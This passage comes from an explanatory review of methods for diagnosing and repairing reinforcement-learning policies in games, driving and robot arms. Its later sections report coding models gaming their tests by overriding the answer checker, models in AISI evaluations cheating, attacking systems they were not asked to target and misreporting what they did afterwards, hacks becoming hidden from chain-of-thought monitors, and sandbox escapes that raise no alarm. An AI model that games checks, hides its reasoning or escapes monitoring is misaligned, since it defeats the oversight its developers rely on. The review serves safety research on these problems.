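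*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives a simpler example of how self-play can leave weaknesses in an agent. In a coin-collecting game, an agent earned a reward of 240 when playing with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a newly trained adversary. The agent had learned to rely on others passing it clockwise, and got stuck when the adversary did not.

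## Driving and robot arms: adding human knowledge through simulation

KataGo lost to loops of stones, probably because self-play almost never produced them. People often know which situations a policy needs to handle, and a simulator lets them add that knowledge to its training. They can state a rule the policy should follow, build a copy of the place where it will work by hand or from a scan, or choose difficult situations for it to train on. This is especially useful for cars and robot arms, which can't safely learn from thousands of real mistakes.

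The usual alternative, domain randomisation, needs less human input. Developers randomly vary the simulator's lighting, textures, camera positions or physics so that the real world resembles one more variation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the visual form of domain randomisation to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using a version that widens the ranges of variation as the policy improves.

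Randomisation doesn't show which variations matter. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five of them separately on robot arms. Varying the camera position and table height helped most, both in simulation and on real robots, while varying the background, lighting and stray objects on the table helped less. Varying all five together worked best. Randomisation still needs some human knowledge, because someone has to set the ranges. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that this often takes careful tuning and substantial effort.

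### A rule about walls, turned through 90 degrees

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEGIBLE, a method that extracts rules from what a policy already does well. It extends these rules to similar situations using relations that a person has stated, then enforces the new rules while the policy runs. The researchers tested it on policies trained with deep Q-learning in six Pac-Man levels and five highway-driving environments.

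To extract the rules, LEGIBLE runs the policy for 600 episodes and records what it does. A tool called LIME varies the inputs around a state to find which ones affect the choice of action. A rule learner then looks for short conditions that predict which action the policy takes, or which action it rates lowest. LEGIBLE keeps a rule only if it is right at least 90 percent of the time and applies in at least 1 percent of cases.

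The human contribution is a metamorphic relation, an idea from software testing. Testers use one when they can't say what the right output is but know how it should change when the input changes. For example, someone who doesn't know the factorial of 21 can still check that a program's answer is 21 times its answer for 20. In Pac-Man, the relation is a quarter turn clockwise:

| Type of rule | Rule found in the policy | The same rule after a quarter turn |
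|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Don't go north if there is a wall to the north | Don't go east if there is a wall to the east |
| Follow | Go north if the nearest pellet is north, Ghost 2 is west, and there is no wall to the north or west | Go east if the nearest pellet is east, Ghost 2 is north, and there is no wall to the east or north |

On the highway, the relations mirror left and right, so a rule about moving to the left lane produces one about moving to the right lane. They also extend a rule about one nearby car to the other cars.

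During play, if the rules that apply recommend exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, LEGIBLE sets the Q-value of every forbidden action to minus infinity, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If enforcing the rotated copies of a rule significantly raises the return, the policy had learned the right behaviour in one direction but not in the others. This locates the fault and explains it in terms a developer can check. In two Pac-Man levels, the agent did better when LEGIBLE stopped it from walking into walls where there was no food. In other directions, the policies had learned to avoid such moves only when several unrelated conditions also held.

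Tappler and colleagues compared these rule sets with random ones of similar size, built from the same kinds of conditions. In Pac-Man, 8 to 16 percent of the rule sets based on human knowledge exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4 percent of the random ones. But random rules exposed more weaknesses in three of the five driving environments. In the basic highway environment, 14 percent of the random rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with 5 percent of the human-informed ones. That 5 percent is close to what chance could produce at the significance threshold used in the study. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the relations may not describe driving very well, or that those policies had other kinds of faults.

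To improve a policy, LEGIBLE combines the rule sets that helped, keeping each one only if it raises the return further. The table shows average returns for five of the 11 environments.

| Environment | Original policy | Trained twice as long | Original policy with rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-sized level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | 27% |
| Pac-Man, full-sized, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | 52% |
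| Fast highway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 115% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |

The paper reports a largest gain of 273 percent, although the average returns for the fast highway imply about 303 percent. By either figure, the rules helped much more than doubling the training did, and they required no retraining.

It is less clear that the human knowledge produced the gains in driving. LEGIBLE tried between about 20 and 120 rule sets per policy and kept the ones that scored well. Searching through random rules in the same way might also have raised the return, particularly on the highway, where random rules exposed more weaknesses. The rules also leave the network unchanged, so the agent walks into walls again once someone removes them.

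### A scanned copy of the kitchen

LEGIBLE needs inputs with names, such as walls and lanes. A robot arm in a kitchen works from camera data, and it is easier to scan the kitchen than to write rules about it. Li, Torne and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, built a system called RialTo that does this in four steps:

1. A person scans the scene with an ordinary scanning app, then uses a simple editor to separate the objects and mark moving parts such as drawers.
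2. A policy learns to imitate about 15 real demonstrations. The researchers run it in the simulated scene and record 15 successful attempts, this time with the exact position of every object.
3. A second policy practises in the simulator by reinforcement learning. It gets a reward only for completing the task, and a further term in its training keeps it close to the recorded attempts.
4. The researchers distil this policy into one that uses only the robot's own sensors, and mix the real demonstrations back into the training.

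Six people without expertise could set up a complex scene in under 15 minutes of active work. The simulated physics was crude, since every object had the same default mass and friction. The researchers relied on the demonstrations to keep the policy from learning movements that would work only in the simulator.

The researchers tested RialTo on eight real tasks, including stacking dishes in a rack and putting books on a shelf. They moved the objects, added distracting ones and disturbed the robot while it worked. RialTo's average success rate was 67 percent better than the baselines'. This is good evidence of better performance in the real world, which most studies in this area lack. But RialTo doesn't diagnose failures. If a plate slips and the new policy picks it up again, the developer still doesn't know why the old policy failed to. The 67 percent figure also combines the benefits of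 the scan, the demonstrations and extensive simulated practice.

### Practising difficult traffic

An accurate simulation of a road is of limited use unless it includes dangerous situations. Developers can search for failures automatically, as MDPFuzz does, or use what people know about where driving goes wrong. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) starts from moments when a human driver took over from the car. It simulates the next two seconds and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to stay close to the human's path and avoid collisions. *RefineDrive* (2026) instead collects cases where the policy itself collided or left the road, trains it by imitation to correct them, and then applies reinforcement learning. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds new road users to reconstructed real scenes, so developers can specify situations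 that the recordings don't contain.

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain a failure before designing practice for the policy. The paper points out that a training program can rate two crashes as equally bad even though their causes differ. One policy may detect an oncoming car too late, while another may detect it in time but steer away too hesitantly to avoid it. Practising more crashes of the same severity wouldn't necessarily correct either fault.

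SPHINX gives every frame of a drive a score for how likely it is to reveal a fault:

ρ = λ₁Γ + λ₂U + λ₃Δ

Γ is the share of a heat map that falls outside the relevant parts of the picture, such as lanes and other vehicles. U measures how much the policy's output varies when SPHINX repeats the calculation with small random changes. Δ measures how abruptly the controls change from one frame to the next, and the λs are weights. A model that can interpret images examines the stretches around the highest-scoring frames and writes a diagnosis. A language model turns the diagnosis into a new traffic scenario, and SPHINX rejects scenarios that break the laws of physics or no longer produce the diagnosed failure. The policy then trains on its original data plus the new scenarios.

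The researchers tested four driving systems, most of which had learned by imitation. They compared SPHINX with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which also use language models to generate scenarios. The table shows the percentage of difficult scenarios that each system completed without an infraction.

| Driving system | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 85.7 |
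| TransFuser | 31.0 | 49.8 | 65.3 | 88.3 |
| TCP | 37.1 | 54.4 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 92.1 |

These are large differences, but the test scenarios came from the same three generators that produced the practice material, and all the driving was simulated. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the three methods differ in much more than whether they diagnose the policy. A more direct test would keep everything else in SPHINX the same and give it diagnoses of a different policy.

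Do and colleagues tested the heat maps by covering parts of the image in a sequence of 13 frames. Covering the highlighted areas changed the steering noticeably, while covering the same number of random patches hardly affected it. This shows that the highlighted areas affected the steering in that sequence, but, as with the Atari saliency maps, it doesn't establish that the written diagnosis is right about how the policy used them.

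### Repair programs for a robot arm

*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows individual faults from diagnosis to retest. The policy is π₀, which learned by imitation to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. The researchers run it 50 times on each simulated task and give the failures to a coding agent based on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

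The agent compares failed attempts with successful ones and looks for the step where things first went wrong. This can be well before the visible failure, as when a robot drops an object because of a poor grasp several seconds earlier. The agent groups failures that have the same cause and writes a program to take over from that step and finish the task. With each program, it must also predict the effect of the change and name an observation that would prove its explanation wrong. It tries the program on one failure, then on two more, and then on the rest of the group.

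Successful runs of these programs become new demonstrations for the policy after some processing. In one test, a policy trained on the raw runs never succeeded. Its success rate rose to 81 percent when the researchers added small random movements to the runs, to 89 percent when they also cut out frames where the arm was idle, and to 95 percent when they discarded runs that fitted poorly with what the model had already learned. The raw runs were probably too smooth and repetitive for the policy to learn how to recover from small errors.

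The main comparison is with a policy that retrained on its own successful attempts:

| Set of tasks | Original policy | Retrained on its own successes | Agentic-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

For three of the LIBERO-10 tasks, Teng and colleagues also report how often each fault occurred before and after the repair. When putting two moka pots on a stove, the arm misaligned itself with a handle in 22 percent of attempts before the repair and in none after. Obstructions on the way to the second pot only fell from 10 to 8 percent. If each failed attempt belongs to just one category, success on this task rose from 26 to 92 percent, a gain of 66 percentage points. The average improvement across all ten tasks was 8.4 points, which is 84 points when summed over the ten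 tasks. The other two tasks in the analysis then account for the remaining 18 points, which leaves no net change in the other seven.

Measuring each fault separately, from starting positions not used in the repair, gives much better evidence of debugging than a higher average score. The evidence is still incomplete, because the coding agent sorted the failures itself and all the tests were in simulation. On a real robot, each attempted repair would require resetting the scene and replaying the arm's movements up to the chosen step. The main comparison also does not show that the diagnoses were necessary, because only Agentic-Teacher's policy received new demonstrations from outside. The paper acknowledges that its tests of the separate components are incomplete and that it still needs to compare methods at equal cost.

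People directly supplied very little of the knowledge in this case. They set up the tools, a library of robot skills and the checks for success, but didn't diagnose any failures or write any repairs.

### The right practice or just more practice?

A policy can improve after retraining simply because it trained for longer. *LaWanle* (2026) checked for this by comparing fine-tuned driving policies with controls trained for 6,000 more steps from the same starting points. On 57 simulated turns, none of the fine-tuned policies did clearly better than the control, and each left the road more often (on 6 to 11 turns, compared with one for the control). One policy, trained on examples of recovering from mistakes, got better at recovering when the simulator pushed the car off course, but not on turns where it had only its own errors to correct. Without the controls, the researchers could easily have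 reported this improvement as a general gain in robustness.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) trains agents by reinforcement learning on 1,000 dangerous scenarios from each of several generators, and a control agent on 1,000 unmodified traffic recordings. Agents trained on the paper's own scenarios, which it builds backwards from the moment of a collision, completed the largest share of ordinary routes. Since the control agent had just as many scenarios, their content must have made the difference. But a program generated the dangerous scenarios without examining the policy, so the result supports practising dangerous situations but doesn't show whether understanding a particular policy's faults helps.

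The most informative control is in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes each policy as a program that controls a robot arm, so no policy is learned by reinforcement or imitation. A second model reads the program and designs scenes that are likely to make it fail. For example, if the program locates an object only once, at the start, the second model might move the object halfway through. The first model then revises the program, keeping a revision only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier one.

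The researchers started from the same programs each time and varied how the practice scenes were chosen. They then tested the results in altered scenes that neither model had seen:

| Source of the practice scenes | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random changes | −0.3 |
| A model that sees only records of the robot's attempts | +2.5 |
| A model that also reads the program | +14.8 |

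The random changes came from the same set of tools, so this is close to a comparison with domain randomisation. Practice on random changes didn't help here, and most of the benefit came from being able to read the policy. This is strong evidence that readability makes a policy easier to repair, at least when a language model reads it. People supplied the human knowledge by writing the guidelines and the list of possible changes. The result doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks, because reading their weights wouldn't help the second model choose what to try.

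Yoo and colleagues also tested the programs on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per condition. The number of successful attempts at putting a can in a box rose from 8 to 20. It rose from 0 to 14 when something hid the can from the main camera, and from 0 to 20 when the box moved during the attempt. The comparison program had no extra practice, so these tests confirm that the improvement carries over to a real robot, but not that reading the program caused it.

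### A simulator that records its reasons

All of these methods depend on the simulator being right about whatever matters for the task. One way to make its mistakes visible is to write it as a set of logical rules. Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a small war game in which two teams on a grid try to reach each other's base. One of the rules is:

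If an agent chooses to move down and the square below it is not blocked, the agent moves down.

The program applies the rules at each time step and records each one it uses. In one record, the red agent moves down three squares, and the blue agent fires along the row that red is about to enter. Red then goes back up two squares, and the bullet passes through the square red has left. A developer can trace each of these changes to a rule of the game, though the record doesn't show why red's network made it turn back.

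The records revealed two faults in the reward used to train the deep Q-learning agents. When the penalty for getting shot was 400, the agent hid behind mountains instead of trying to win. Halving the penalty produced more balanced play. A large penalty for firing without ammunition made the agent avoid shooting, so the researchers reduced it to 10. They don't report scores before and after these changes, and a developer might have noticed the hiding just by watching the game. But unlike most studies of simulation, this case includes a diagnosis and a repair.

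The logical simulator was also up to about a thousand times faster than two established simulators, StarCraft II and AFSIM (which the US military uses). A policy that won 97.6 percent of its games in the logical version won every game in the other two. With five agents per team, the win rates were 79.4 percent in the logical version, 78.8 percent in StarCraft II and 79.0 percent in AFSIM. These results confirm that the rules reproduce the game correctly, but they don't show whether the game resembles real combat, because Mukherji and colleagues set up the same simple scenario in all three simulators.

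### Finding the simulator errors that matter

Nobody can write rules for everything a robot or a car might encounter, so researchers increasingly use world models, simulators that learn from data to predict what happens next and what reward follows. A world model makes many small errors, most of them harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the few that cause a policy to fail in the real world.

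The first example uses Pong. Ordinary Pong represents the world model, and a version in which the screen sometimes goes black represents the real world. An agent that scores a perfect 21 in the first scores only 15 in the second. The screen goes black 15 times in a game of about 1,860 steps, but only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, cause the loss. The effect is also delayed. The agent loses a point at step 600 because it couldn't see the screen 64 steps earlier.

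The method asks what would have happened if the world model had been right at a given step. It replays the recorded game but lets the world model produce the outcome of that step. If the game then departs from the recording, the world model generates the rest of it. Correcting one step at a time isn't enough to divide the blame, because the effect of one correction can depend on the others. The researchers therefore use Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which someone could make the corrections:

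φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! ÷ T!] × [v(Z ∪ {t}) − v(Z)]

Here T is the number of steps, Z is a set of steps that doesn't include t, and v(Z) is the number of points recovered by correcting the steps in Z. The sum is over all such sets. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the steps in Z come before t in a random order.

Suppose correcting step 536 alone brings the score back to 21, because the rest of the game then runs without blackouts, while correcting step 1,311 alone brings it to 17. The calculation for these two steps is:

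| Step | Points recovered if corrected first | Points recovered if corrected second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 536 | 21 − 15 = 6 | 21 − 17 = 4 | 5 |
| 1,311 | 17 − 15 = 2 | 21 − 21 = 0 | 1 |

The values add up to the six points lost. The earlier step gets most of the blame partly because correcting it also removes the later blackout, so the values may not be a reliable ranking of how serious each error was in itself.

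An exact calculation for the whole game would involve 2¹⁸⁶⁰ combinations of steps. The researchers avoid this with a recursive search. They split the game in half and calculate a value for each half as if it were a single step. Each half contains one of the two harmful blackouts, so both matter, and they split both again. Of the resulting quarters, only the second and third matter, so they drop the other two. They repeat this for 11 rounds, until they reach single steps. They never consider more than four blocks at once, so each round involves at most 16 combinations.

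For a recording of 3,000 steps, the search needed 156 simulated games and always found the harmful blackouts. The same calculation without the splitting needed about 4,200 games for a recording of 300 steps, and usually failed on longer recordings within the limit of 5,000 games. The search also worked in two altered versions of CoinRun, one where coins sometimes carried a penalty and one where wind sometimes cut jumps short.

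The search relies on harmful errors being rare and all changing the return in the same direction. If one error in a block lost the agent a point and another gained it one, the block could look harmless and the search would discard both. Li and colleagues argue that errors in world models usually accumulate instead of cancelling out. They found this in DIAMOND, a learned model of Pong, which overestimated the agent's return by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 points after 2,000.

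The researchers tested the method on DIAMOND by inserting real outcomes into its predictions until it predicted the real score. In one game, DIAMOND wrongly predicted that the ball would get past the opponent at step 66, and correcting step 61 was enough to fix this. Over 14 games, choosing the steps by Shapley value took an average of 2.7 corrections. Choosing the steps where the predicted picture was furthest from the real one took 6.0, so the steps that look most wrong are often not the best ones to correct.

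This tests debugging, because it scores an explanation by whether the repair works. But the repair applies to a single recorded game. The researchers didn't retrain the world model on the steps they identified, or train a policy in the corrected model, so they haven't shown that the diagnosis leads to a better policy. The method has the practical advantage of needing only one recording from the real world, since all the replays take place in the world model, whereas RICE has to return the environment itself to the critical moment.

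Li and colleagues found a more specific fault in a world model for a robot arm that moves a cube. The model predicted success in 21 of 23 real attempts that failed. In one, the arm had dropped the cube, but the model predicted that it would pick the cube up again. A policy that practised in such a simulator could learn that dropping things has no consequences. *XPACE* (2026), which describes a world model for a humanoid robot, warns that a simulator trained only on successful demonstrations may predict success even when the actions are wrong. Its developers added recordings of failed attempts to the simulator's training data, but not to the data that the policy imitates. They then used the simulator to generate examples of the robot going off course and recovering, and trained the policy to imitate them. They report that the real robot completed more of its tasks afterwards.

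## Coding models that learned to cheat their tests

The language models that diagnosed failing robot arms and wrote repairs for them are policies too. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement to write code, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each action is the next token. The episode ends when the program is complete, and the reward usually comes from running it on a set of tests. Many models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. A Pong network or a Go program leaves no such record, so researchers have to work out what it relies on from heat maps, probes and altered games. With a language model, they can start by reading the chain of thought, although it may be incomplete or may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

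### A checker that the model can replace

Reward hacking in coding usually means passing the tests without solving the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies it in an environment with a deliberate loophole. The model gets 0.5 points for Python code that compiles and, in the standard version, 3 more if the program passes every test. The loophole is that the program can define a function with the same name as the one that checks the answers. Python then runs the model's function instead, which can mark any answer correct.

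| Program | Points for compiling | Points for passing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solution that replaces the checker | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Cheating earns no more than a correct solution, but on a hard problem it may be the only way the model gets the 3 points. GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, samples several answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose seven of eight answers are honest but wrong and earn 0.5 each, while the eighth replaces the checker and earns 3.5. The average is (7 × 0.5 + 3.5) ÷ 8 = 0.875, which puts the cheating answer 2.625 points above average and each honest one 0.375 below. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and the honest attempts less likely. If the model had solved the problem honestly all eight times, the rewards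 would be equal and it would learn nothing from them.

The researchers trained the model ten times from different random starting points. They compared it with the same model before training and with one trained without the loophole, to separate the effect of the loophole from that of coding practice. Because they built the loophole themselves, they could measure how often the model used it.

Developers don't normally have a list of loopholes to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for unplanned cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems that were not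 the target, including the one they were running on. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

Cheating did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable. AISI thinks this means training details matter as well as capability. But it tested finished models, so its results don't show which part of training was responsible.

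### Reading the reasoning

When a model writes "I can't solve this, so I'll replace the checker" in its reasoning, a developer can see both the fault and a possible explanation. The program alone is often more ambiguous, because a programmer might reuse a function's name by accident. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor is usually a second language model, since nobody can read everything a model writes in training.

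The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores detection with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90 percent of cheats and passes 95 percent of honest solutions scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average.

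The measure doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes different tests easier to compare but can be misleading about the work involved. If only ten solutions in 1,000 cheat, the monitor that scored 0.855 catches nine of them and also flags about 50 honest ones. The score depends on both the model and the monitor. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and a better one might extract more information from the same reasoning.

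*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. AISI's cheating tests show some of this fragility, because models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

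Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI used its own monitor to check both the models' reasoning and their actions, but it still treats the counts as lower bounds.

TRACE, a method described in *hacktrace* (2026), uses a model's reasoning to look for cheating but doesn't depend on the cheating being stated there. Researchers cut the reasoning short, force the model to answer, and measure its reward. If a few lines of reasoning are enough for full reward on a hard problem, the model may have a shortcut. It may also just be good at the problem, so a developer would still have to look at the program.

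### Retraining without losing the evidence

Penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating can hide the intent without removing the behaviour. Google measured something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. When training put pressure on the reasoning, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

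If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

A developer who counted only the hacks visible in the reasoning would conclude that cheating had fallen by about 10 percent. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop.

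Developers can instead base the penalty on the model's activations, using a linear probe like those that read the Sokoban network's plans. *hacktrace* cites a 2025 comparison of penalties, screening and a technique called inoculation prompting, in which a probe penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking. But a model could also learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect, so *hacktrace* tracks how well detection works as the policy changes. It also checks whether honest, correct solutions survive, because a penalty that affected those too could reduce cheating but make the model a worse programmer.

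In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model to cheat during training and remove the instruction afterwards, hoping that it learns to cheat when asked without acquiring a general tendency to cheat. Anthropic, which published a study of the technique in 2025, cites work by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also cites Tan and colleagues, who found that the technique can prevent emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

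The technique has practical limits. Anthropic's researchers expected prompts that were better at bringing out the bad behaviour to give more protection, but the relationship was noisy, so it may be hard to pick a good prompt in advance. In some cases, more passes through the training data weakened the protection.

Other researchers have tried to repair the reasoning itself. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning R and output A is:

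I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. Suppose a model cheats half the time, and the only uncertainty is whether it will cheat on this problem, so H(A) is 1 bit. If the reasoning always reveals whether the model will cheat, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning reads the same either way, the mutual information is zero.

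No monitor takes part in this training, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitoring improved in all three. The method makes faults easier to detect and explain, but it doesn't by itself stop the cheating. The three models' reasoning had also been degraded on purpose, so the method may not work as well on a model whose reasoning degraded in ordinary training.

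### Models that need to write less down

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI warned that monitoring was likely to get harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in AISI's tests, "some faster than we anticipated".

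One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model capable of this much unwritten reasoning could also plan a cheat without writing it down. Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

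In a third test, models were told to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

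Models may behave differently in use than in tests like these. In one of AISI's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Reasoning without writing improved with some changes to the network's design and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over writing. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor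 through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Developers can't easily avoid this by giving up better text prediction, because it is a basic aim of training a language model.

The evidence on how well models control their reasoning is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at it, and that control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, can have the opposite effect. Control also hasn't changed steadily from one model to the next. Cheng points out that in October the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody had noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

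### What reinforcement changes inside the model

If the reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on the network's internal activity. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used it to find out what training by reinforcement had changed in a small language model that practised mathematics. They took activations from the original model and from 13 snapshots during training. On all of these together they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Using the same autoencoder throughout meant that they could follow each feature from start to finish:

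Δ = average activation at the end − average activation at the start

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The biggest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. The features that strengthened mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps. Some of the features that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem.

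This suggested that the model had mainly learned to present its answers differently. The grader gave credit only when an answer was correct and in a required format, so the researchers tested whether the features explained the gain by adding them to the original model's activations, without any training:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
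| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |
| Original, with the features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |

The paper estimates that, overall, adding the features recovers around 80 percent of the gain from training, although in this test it recovered all of it. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. A developer who saw only the score would have thought the model had become more than three times as good at mathematics. With 2,000 more steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so reinforcement can also improve the reasoning, but more slowly.

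The researchers took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the untrained model 64 times on each. On average, 23.5 percent of the samples were right, and the model solved every problem at least once. Training had made the model more likely to give successful answers that it could already produce.

If cheating works the same way, developers could look for it before training by sampling many answers and checking for rare ones that pass the tests for the wrong reason. This is a guess, because Du and colleagues studied models with only 1.5 billion parameters solving mathematics problems without cheating, but testing it on coding models would take little effort.

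### Tracing a web agent's mistakes

Finding what changed during training is easier than finding out why an agent made a particular mistake. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the mistakes of an agent that used live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page, but in 32.6 percent of 2,071 steps it made up an action instead. When looking for a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked on "Shop". It had often settled on a strategy, such as searching, that the page didn't support.

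A linear probe could partly predict these mistakes before the agent had written a word of its answer. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it scored a randomly chosen invented action above a randomly chosen valid one 80 percent of the time. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the invented actions but disrupted 7 percent of the valid ones. If those rates held for every step, the number of mistakes would fall from about 675 to about 199, of which 98 would be new.

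This is promising as a repair but doesn't explain much. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the direction depended partly on the format. The researchers also looked for the components responsible by strengthening some and weakening others. The best of many combinations fixed only 8.9 percent of the mistakes, and another fixed 5.9 percent while breaking 27.6 percent of the valid actions. They could show that the list of actions influenced the agent's choice, but not what in a particular list caused a mistake. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history, so the relevant information wasn't in the same place each time.

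Aghzal and colleagues argue that the usual methods suit short, fixed inputs, where researchers can change one word and compare the results. When the team removed the valid action an agent had chosen, the agent made up an action only 38 percent of the time, and the original and altered runs soon had too little in common to compare.

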